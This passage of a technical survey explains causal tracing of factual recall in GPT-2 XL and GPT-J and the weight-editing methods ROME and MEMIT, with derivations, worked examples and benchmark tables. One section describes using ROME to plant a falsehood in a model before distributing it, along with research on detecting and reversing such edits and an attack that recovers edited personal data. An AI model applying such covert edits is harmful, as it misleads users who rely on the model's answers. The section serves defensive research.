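Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability after restoring the state $h_i^{(l)}$. The total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of that state are

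$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad IE = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for the Space Needle prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose, purely for illustration, that restoring one state raises the probability to 0.60. The indirect effect is then 0.599, and the share of the loss recovered is

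$$\frac{IE}{TE} = \frac{0.60 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.65$$

A share near 1 means this one state contains almost everything the model needs to produce the answer, even though the other subject tokens are still corrupted, while a share near 0 means restoring it makes almost no difference.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

The main experiment used 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, though it gave the right token an average probability of only 27.0 per cent. Noise lowered this to 8.5 per cent, averaged over ten random draws for each statement. Meng and colleagues report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

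Restoring single states had strong effects in two places. One was, unsurprisingly, in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The other was in the middle layers at the last subject token ("le" in the Space Needle prompt). The average indirect effect there peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), at 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. The paper's appendix puts the average probability after this restoration at 15.0 per cent, a gain of only about 6.5 points. It gives the same figure for a separate measurement on MLP layers, so one of the two may be a copying error.

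The group then asked whether attention or the MLP layers produced the early effect. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention outputs. Attention outputs had the larger effect at the final token of the prompt.

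Meng and colleagues also tested whether a restored state already contains the facts that later attention layers will pick up, or only a clean version of the name that the MLP layers above it still have to process. They restored the state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. This suggests that the MLP layers in between add information about the subject that the answer depends on.

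### The same pattern in GPT-J

For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts the model predicted correctly. Freezing the MLP outputs again removed much of the effect of early states. The results with and without freezing differed most at layers 3 to 8, and the group chose these layers for editing.

Unlike in GPT-2 XL, attention in the very first layers of GPT-J had a strong effect at the last subject token. The ROME paper had suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in GPT-J. The follow-up test gave this little support, because freezing attention at the last subject token did not change the curve. Meng and colleagues concluded that early attention probably assembles the subject's name from its separate tokens. Traces of GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and GPT-NeoX also showed an early MLP site, although its peak layer varied.

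### The localized-storage hypothesis

From these traces the MIT group proposed a mechanism. The MLP layers in the middle of the network receive an encoding of the subject and output properties that the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream at the last subject token, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis places factual recall

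- in the MLP modules,
- at specific middle layers,
- at the last token of the subject.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that no layer in the middle range has a special role, so any of them could store any fact equally well. They cited Zhao and colleagues (2021), who found that swapping the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cited other work in which arbitrary swaps badly damaged performance, and pointed out that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

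Tracing changes activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It can show that the state at "le" carries information about the Space Needle, but the hypothesis that nearby weight matrices store that information is a further inference. The MIT group recognized this and built ROME partly to test the hypothesis. Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not identify the best layer to edit.

### Noise or a different subject

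The result depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. The MIT group used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was too small to divide meaningfully among the states. Two other noise distributions, one uniform and one matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, gave smaller but still usable effects. To test whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last corrupted one, the group also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat, but the peak stayed at the last subject token.

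All of these checks used noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead replaced the subject with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". Activation patching is the general name for this kind of experiment. They built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. With noise they found a clear peak around layer 16, as the MIT group had, but with swapped subjects the peak was barely visible. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

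Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal states that did not occur in training, so that restoring one component repairs damage that would not arise in normal use. Their evidence comes from a different task on a smaller GPT-2 model. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John gave a book to someone, the model should predict "Mary", and certain attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) copy that name. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads then recovered only 0.49 of the model's preference for the correct name, compared with 1.04, or full recovery, when the experimenters swapped names instead of adding noise.

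They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. Swapping also tests for less. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so a restored state can bring back only what distinguishes them, and this alone could lower the peak. The comparison does show that the height of the peak in the MIT group's traces is partly due to the noise.

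### Probability or logit difference

The choice of score affects the third part of the hypothesis, the importance of the last subject token. Meng and colleagues measured changes in the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores (before conversion to probabilities) for the right answer and for a rival such as "Rome", partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In the Space Needle example, corruption had already reduced the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001, so no component could lower it by more than that.

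Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP outputs over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by that for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the effect is measured by probability, the last subject token has clearly the largest effect, whether the subject is corrupted with noise or swapped for another. When it is measured by logit difference, that token's lead is small with swapped subjects, and the middle tokens have a larger effect with noise. This is a more serious problem for the hypothesis than a lower peak, because it concerns the location of the effect as well as its size.

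### Windows and averages

The ten-layer windows also make the MLP site look sharper than single-layer measurements. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Restoring a window together may prevent corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can do alone. Either way, a peak "at layer 17" refers to a band of layers around 17. The MIT group had interpreted the negligible single-layer effects as a sign that information builds up over many layers.

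Averages over many facts conceal a good deal of variation. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each statement, the average probability rose to 19.5 per cent, more than they obtained at any fixed layer. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many with peaks outside the range that MEMIT edits, for example at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. (They count from 1, so MEMIT's range is layers 4 to 9 in their numbering.)

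The token that most affects the answer also varies. In the ROME paper's examples, the first word of "Windows Media Player" triggers the recall of Microsoft, and "Electric" in "Mitsubishi Electric" contributes little to the answer Tokyo. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, GPT-2 XL seems to rely mainly on the word "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than the recall of a fact about her.

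Rewording a prompt about the same fact can move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20 with three wordings, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14 with two. These few examples come from a demonstration of a software tool, not a systematic study, but they give reason to distrust a layer number obtained from a single prompt.

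### What a different kind of intervention found

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the same two models by blocking parts of the computation instead of adding noise. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. Their method, attention knockout, is used to find where information moves from one token to another, whereas causal tracing is used to find states that contain the needed information.

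The researchers prevented the final token from attending to the subject tokens in a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent and had the most effect in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives the relation first and then the subject's information.

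To find out what the last subject token contains by then, Geva and colleagues converted its hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary words, using the same step that turns the model's final state into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

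This supports the MIT group's findings on the roles of the MLP layers and the last subject token, without adding noise. The conversion into words is only approximate, especially in early layers. Geva and colleagues also found the relevant MLP layers spread across the early part of the network, whereas the MIT group had emphasised the middle.

The larger disagreement is over attention in the upper layers, which in the MIT group's account only copies a finished result to the end of the prompt. But Geva and colleagues found that just before this step the right answer ranked, on average, about 1,000th among the words encoded at the last subject token. The attention output then put it first, so this step selects one attribute from many. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer put the right answer first for 68.2 per cent of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3 per cent. In 30.2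 per cent of the cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to it (39.3 per cent in GPT-J). Some factual associations therefore appear to be stored in attention weights, which neither ROME nor MEMIT changes.

### Tracing as a measuring tool since 2025

Researchers still use causal tracing and have adapted it to address some of these problems. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. Its metric is the logit difference between CounterFact's true and false objects, as Zhang and Nanda recommended, and it keeps only facts for which the clean and noisy runs differ enough to measure. Because several components may matter only in combination, *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*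 (2026) searches for sets of components to intervene on together. The original procedure is the special case in which the set has one component.

Comparisons between models need a further correction, because the same noise can lower the probability of the correct answer far more in one model than in another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore divides each indirect effect by the total effect for that fact, as in the Space Needle calculation above. The paper studies a type of model that generates text by filling in masked positions instead of always writing from left to right. All four models in the study had the two sites that the MIT group had described, an early one at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late one dominated by attention. Even the corrected figures are hard to compare, because traces tend to be sharper for facts that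 a model is more confident about. The early MLP site also does not dominate in every newer model, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that attention mattered more than the MLP layers in Qwen models.

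## Writing one fact with a rank-one update: ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes a new fact by changing one weight matrix, the down-projection of a middle MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near the centre of the range of layers where their causal traces showed an MLP effect. If the model recalls facts about a subject at that layer, changing what the matrix outputs for the subject's name should change the fact wherever the model uses it.

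### A weight matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat the down-projection matrix, written simply as $W$ from here on, as a memory. The vector $k$ that enters it is a key, and the layer's output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. Kohonen and Anderson had described such linear associative memories in 1972. To store many pairs of keys and values, one puts the keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values in the columns of $V$, and looks for the $W$ that minimises

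$$\|WK - V\|^2$$

A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so a matrix can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 6,400 independent keys. Beyond that number, the stored pairs interfere with one another, and adding a new pair usually disturbs the old ones. ROME's formula minimizes this disturbance.

In 2020, David Bau and colleagues used a rank-one update to insert new key-value pairs into the layers of an image generator, which changed what it drew. Meng, Bau and colleagues later applied the method to language models in ROME.

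### Finding the key and the value

Suppose the edit is to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first needs the key that the layer produces for "Space Needle", so it runs the model on text ending in that name and reads off $k$ at the last subject token. This vector varies with the text that precedes the name, so ROME puts short random passages, generated by the model itself, in front of the name and averages the results:

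$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and $x_j$ is one of the random prefixes. The paper's main text gives $N$ as 50, while its appendix on implementation gives 20 prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The exact number seems to matter little. Using longer prefixes or more of them changed ROME's overall score on CounterFact by at most 0.1, though using none lowered it from 89.2 to 86.1.

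The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris". ROME finds one by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the model run, and adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

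where $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place and $P$ its ordinary prediction. The first term falls as the new object $o^*$ ("Paris") becomes more probable after the edit prompt $p$, again with random prefixes. The second compares predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", with those of the unedited model, so a vector that turned the Space Needle into a French restaurant would incur a penalty. The search runs for at most 20 steps and leaves every weight as it was. The best $z$ becomes the value $v_*$.

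The second term reduces what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift" but does not always prevent it. After a ROME edit attributing the Sega video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game in one sample as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit.

The words "is in the city of" come after the name, so they influence only the choice of $v_*$. After the edit, the layer returns something close to $v_*$ whenever the subject's name appears, whatever the question. The new vector therefore has to encode everything else the model needs from this layer about the Space Needle, and the prompt "Space Needle is a" is the only explicit check that it does.

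### Inserting the pair

What remains is to find a new matrix $W'$ that sends $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can:

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

This is least squares with one equality constraint, which has a textbook solution. Introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the output, and write

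$$L(W', \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(W'k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

If the original $W$ was the least-squares solution for the old pairs, it satisfies the same equation without the last term, $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Subtracting one from the other removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, which is symmetric and which the derivation assumes to be invertible, the result is

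$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the edit requires and the value the layer currently returns. Like MEND's change for a single token, the update is an outer product, so it has rank one.

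Gradient training on text is not designed to solve this least-squares problem, so the assumption about $W$ is doubtful. But the same formula for $W'$ can be derived without assuming anything about how $W$ arose or listing the stored values. Among all matrices that send $k_*$ to $v_*$, $W'$ is the one that changes the layer's outputs for the keys in $K$ by the smallest total squared amount.

It does need $C$, which describes the keys that occur at the layer in ordinary use. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors, taken at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and not only at the names of subjects. They averaged $kk^\top$ over this sample without subtracting the mean. Averaging instead of summing doesn't change the update, because $C^{-1}$ appears once in the update and once in the denominator of $\Lambda$, so any constant factor cancels. The estimate depends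 on the model and the layer but not on the fact, so the same estimate can be used for every edit to that layer. Once it had been calculated, a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one GPU.

### A worked example

Take a layer whose keys and values have only two entries. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

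which is what four keys $(1,0)$ and one key $(0,1)$ would produce. The key $(1,0)$ is thus common in ordinary text and $(0,1)$ is rare. The edit should make $k = (1,1)$ return $v = (1,3)$. At present it returns $(1,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$.

Then $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and $\Lambda = (0,2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$. The update and the new matrix are

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

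and $W'k = (1,\ 0.4 + 2.6) = (1, 3)$, as required. The common key $(1,0)$ now returns $(1, 0.4)$, a shift of 0.4.

An update that ignored $C$ would be $(v - Wk)k^\top/\|k\|^2$. *SALVE* (2025) uses this simpler form, adapted from ROME, to suppress one class in an image classifier. In the example it equals

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update without $C$ also sends $k$ to $v$, but it shifts every ordinary key by 1.0. ROME shifts the common key by only 0.4 but the rare key $(0,1)$ by 1.6. Over all five ordinary keys, the squared shifts add up to $4 \times 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2$ with $C$ and to $5$ without it.

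Because the update has rank one, it pushes the output in the same direction for every key. Only the size of the push varies. A key $x$ receives the fraction

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}x}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

of the full change. If a different context moved the subject's key in the example from $(1,1)$ to $(1, 0.8)$, the edit would deliver 84 per cent of the intended change. This fraction governs generalization, since the subject's key in a new context must stay close to $k_*$ for the edit to take hold. It also governs specificity, because another subject with a similar key receives a share of the same push.

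How much a subject's key varies appears to depend on the layer. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the keys for one subject were very similar across prompt templates at the lowest layer that MEMIT edits. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, ROME edits in higher layers still succeeded on the edit prompt but carried over to rephrasings markedly less well. The paper proposes that this happens because the subject's key drifts away from $k_*$ when the wording changes.

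### ROME against fine-tuning and MEND in 2022

Meng and colleagues compared the editors on 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. "Constrained" fine-tuning limits how far any single weight may move.

| Model | Editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
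| | Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | KnowledgeEditor | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| | MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| | ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| | MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| | ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

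Nearly every editor could make the model repeat the new fact, but the methods compared with ROME failed on rewordings, on neighbouring subjects, or on both. Fine-tuned GPT-J preferred the new object for 96.6 per cent of rewordings, but also for about nine in ten prompts about neighbouring subjects (10.3 per cent specificity). Constrained fine-tuning preserved facts about neighbouring subjects about as well as ROME did, but its edits worked on fewer than half of the rewordings.

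These scores count passes and failures, and all the editors look worse when judged by the underlying probabilities. On GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit, the new object's probability exceeded the true object's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 points on rewordings, so the edit carried over to new wordings but was noticeably weaker. The margin dropped from 98.8 to 46.6 points for plain fine-tuning and from 70.9 to 12.2 for MEND.

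One weakness of the comparison is that the MEND in the table was trained on Wikipedia passages rather than facts, although retraining it on CounterFact lowered its overall score. Another is that fine-tuning changed a single layer, as ROME does, but a different one (layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, chosen by a search on 50 records). The table therefore doesn't show whether ROME's lead comes from the layer, the closed-form update or the way it finds $v_*$.

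ROME also did well on smaller models, with overall scores of 87.4 on GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) and 88.2 on GPT-2 Large (774 million). Its score rose with model size up to GPT-J, partly because the larger models answered more of the neighbour prompts correctly even before editing.

The methods' scores were much closer on zsRE. Over 10,000 records, ROME scored 99.8 on efficacy and 88.1 on rewordings. A version of MEND trained on zsRE scored 99.4 and 99.3, and a similarly trained KnowledgeEditor scored 92.4 and 90.0. Without training on any examples, ROME matched MEND, the best learned editor, on efficacy and trailed it by 11 points on rewordings. All three stayed within a point of the unedited model on zsRE's lenient specificity test.

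### What readers noticed in the edited text

Fifteen unpaid volunteers evaluated text generated by GPT-2 XL for 50 different edits. For each edit, they ranked passages from the ROME-edited model, the model after constrained fine-tuning, and the unedited model for consistency with the new fact and for fluency. Each question received 150 ratings. Between the two edited models, volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rank ROME's text as more consistent, but 1.3 times as likely to rank the fine-tuned model's text as more fluent.

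The automatic measure did not detect this loss of fluency. ROME and constrained fine-tuning had nearly equal entropy scores (621.9 and 621.4). Readers sometimes noticed faults subtler than repetition. After an edit that made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the ROME-edited model began a passage about the language spoken in Tirana's twin city but soon moved on to the Chinese economy and the exchange rate of the yuan. All three raters found this text the most consistent but preferred the fine-tuned model's prose.

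Some passages sensibly applied the new fact to details the edit had not mentioned. After ROME moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond nearby, and GPT-J mentioned Edinburgh Castle. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister. Its description of Robert Millikan, another physicist, did not change, but after MEND made the same edit, GPT-2 XL put Millikan in medicine too.

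### Limits that the MIT group stated

After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL also generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. When another edit turned the ice hockey player Marián Hossa into a baseball player, the generated text described him as the first African-American in the big leagues. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will fill in plausible claims like these without evidence, and that most are likely to be false. They advise against relying on language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings.

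The correct consequences of an edit are not always clear. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an outside tester of ROME, argues that editing a model's understanding would be an underspecified task even with an ideal tool. For example, an instruction to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not specify whether someone moved it there or Gustave Eiffel built it there, and the two versions imply different histories of Paris.

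ROME's other stated limits follow from its design. An edit works in only one direction, because a prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" does not contain the Space Needle's name, so the layer never produces the key whose value the edit changed. Meng and colleagues also designed ROME to edit one fact at a time. The formula guarantees the new pair but protects everything else only on average, through $C$, so nothing specifically protects the first edit from a second. Some single edits broke the model immediately. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced this failure to irregularities in ROME's code.

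### Detecting and reversing an edit

ROME is also useful to someone who wants to plant a falsehood in a model and pass the model on, because an edit takes two seconds and leaves other answers almost unchanged. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked what a defender could do with only the edited weights, without having the original model or knowing which fact to check.

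Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing edits uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components ordered by size. The rank-one matrix that ROME adds is large because the search for $v_*$ pushes the new object's probability close to certainty. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as those of the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. They therefore deleted the largest few components and tested whether the old answer came back. The table gives the best result for each model over 310 CounterFact edits, scored on the next token.

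| Model | Components deleted | Original answer restored (%) | Edited answer still present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

In one case, the edited GPT-2 XL placed the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, but it answered Athens again after the deletion. Removing a single component restored 87 per cent of the answers in GPT-2 XL but only 5 per cent in Llama-3, where the edit is spread over several of the largest components. Llama-3 performed as well on six standard language tasks after the deletions as it had with the edit in place.

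The same operation can show that someone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model gave to ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 with its original weights and 2.46 with edited ones. For Llama-3, the averages were closer, at 1.36 and 1.84. The GPT models also show a clearer sign of editing. A ROME edit pulls most rows of the matrix in one direction, which makes them far more similar to one another than the rows of any unedited layer. Llama-3 shows no such increase in similarity.

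Youssef and colleagues could also recover the planted object. They made 600 edits, inserted each edited matrix into the model, and trained the other weights of that layer to output the matching object in response to a fixed, meaningless input. On edits not used in training, this identified the object 99 per cent of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91 per cent for Qwen2.5. It worked nearly as well for kinds of relation absent from the training set. A defender would still need to know or guess which editing method the attacker had used. The approach also depends on the edit being conspicuous. Against AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME that confines its changes to directions that the knowledge being preserved does not use, it found the object less than 3 per cent of the time.

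Anyone who holds the weights from both before and after an edit can learn more. Subtracting one matrix from the other gives $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, and multiplying by $C$ leaves $\Lambda k_*^\top$, in which every row is a multiple of the subject's key. In the worked example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.6 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

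and the second row points along $(1,1)$, the key of the edited subject. Sun and colleagues built an attack on this property, which compares the recovered direction with the keys of candidate subjects to find the one that matches. Their concern is privacy. If a developer uses an editor of this family to remove someone's personal details from a published model, the difference between the two versions can reveal whose details they were, and the older version will still supply them.

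## Writing thousands of facts at once: MEMIT

ROME inserts one new key-value pair into one matrix, and its formula does not preserve the pairs it inserted earlier. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) solves for a batch of new pairs together and spreads the change over several layers.

### Solving for a batch

Let the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ be the old keys and values of a down-projection matrix, and those of $K_1$ and $V_1$ the keys and values of the new facts. MEMIT looks for the matrix that fits both sets as closely as possible:

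$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \; \|WK_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|WK_1 - V_1\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations of least squares:

$$W_1\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$$

As in ROME's derivation, assume that the original matrix $W_0$ was the least-squares solution for the old pairs alone, so that $W_0K_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Writing $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta$ and subtracting this equation leaves

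$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = (V_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^\top$$

Now let $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$, and let $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$ be the gap between the values the edits require and those the layer currently returns. Then

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The assumption about $W_0$ is again unnecessary. Replacing $V_0$ with $W_0K_0$, the layer's actual outputs for the old keys, gives the same formula.

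The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for overlap among the new keys, whereas MEND adds up its changes without correcting for this overlap. MALMEN's later correction of MEND has the same form as MEMIT's update, with a multiple of the identity matrix in place of $C_0$.

### A soft fit instead of an exact one

ROME forces the layer to return the new value exactly. MEMIT treats any shortfall on a new fact as an error to balance against disturbance of the old keys. The worked example for ROME shows the difference. There $W_0$ was the identity matrix, $C_0$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the key $k = (1,1)$ was supposed to return $(1,3)$, a gap of $(0,2)$. For this single edit,

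$$C_0 + kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.22 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the edited layer returns about $(1, 2.11)$. The update points in the same direction as ROME's but is only five-ninths as large. It also does less harm, because the squared shifts of the five ordinary keys add up to 0.99, compared with 3.2 for ROME. For any single edit, MEMIT closes the fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the gap, where $s = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$.

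A soft fit can also handle batches that have no exact solution. Since the relation does not affect the key, an edit to Michael Jordan's sport and an edit to his citizenship share a key but require different values. No single matrix can map that key to both values, so least squares produces a compromise. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) argues more generally for relaxing the constraint, because thousands of exact requirements would probably conflict or severely damage the model.

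How far the fit falls short depends on the size of $C_0$. Meng and colleagues took the same Wikipedia estimate that ROME uses and multiplied it by a weight:

$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

The factor $\lambda$ would cancel in ROME's formula, but here it sets the balance between old and new associations. One can think of it as the number of typical old keys weighed against the new facts. In the worked example, multiplying $C_0$ by 10 would make the second output 1.22, while dividing it by 10 would make it 2.85. For GPT-J the group used $\lambda = 15{,}000$. Larger values improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization, and the overall score peaked at around 10,000.

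### From layer 3 to layer 8

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits the six layers from 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown the strongest MLP effect. Let $L = 8$ be the last of them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each fact $i$, find a target hidden state $z_i$ at layer $L$ and the last subject token. Gradient descent adjusts the state until the model gives the new object a high probability after the edit prompt, with random prefixes as in ROME. The weights stay fixed during this search.
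2. Start at layer 3. Run the model and record each subject's key $k_i^l$ at the current layer $l$ and its present hidden state $h_i^L$ at layer $L$.
3. Assign the current layer a share of the remaining gap:

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

4. Use the shares as the columns of $R$, compute $\Delta$ for this layer, and add it to the weights.
5. Move up one layer and repeat from step 2 with the changed weights.

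Step 1 searches for a new value of the whole hidden state, the running sum that all six layers contribute to, whereas ROME searches for a new output of one MLP layer. For GPT-J, the group limited the length of the change to three-quarters of the length of the original state.

The denominator in step 3 is the number of layers left to edit. The update to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the update to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which is meant to close the rest. If every update hit its target and nothing else changed, each layer would close one-sixth of the original gap. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this calculation ignores fitting errors and the effect of each change on later attention and MLP layers, and that a single pass often leaves the state noticeably short of $z_i$.

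Recomputing the gap after each step makes up for part of this. Suppose, for illustration, that each update delivers 80 per cent of its share and that the change reaches layer 8 intact. Editing one layer would leave 20 per cent of the gap, whereas editing six layers in turn would leave about 5 per cent. The later layers would close more of the gap than the earlier ones, from 13 per cent of the original gap at layer 3 to 20 per cent at layer 8.

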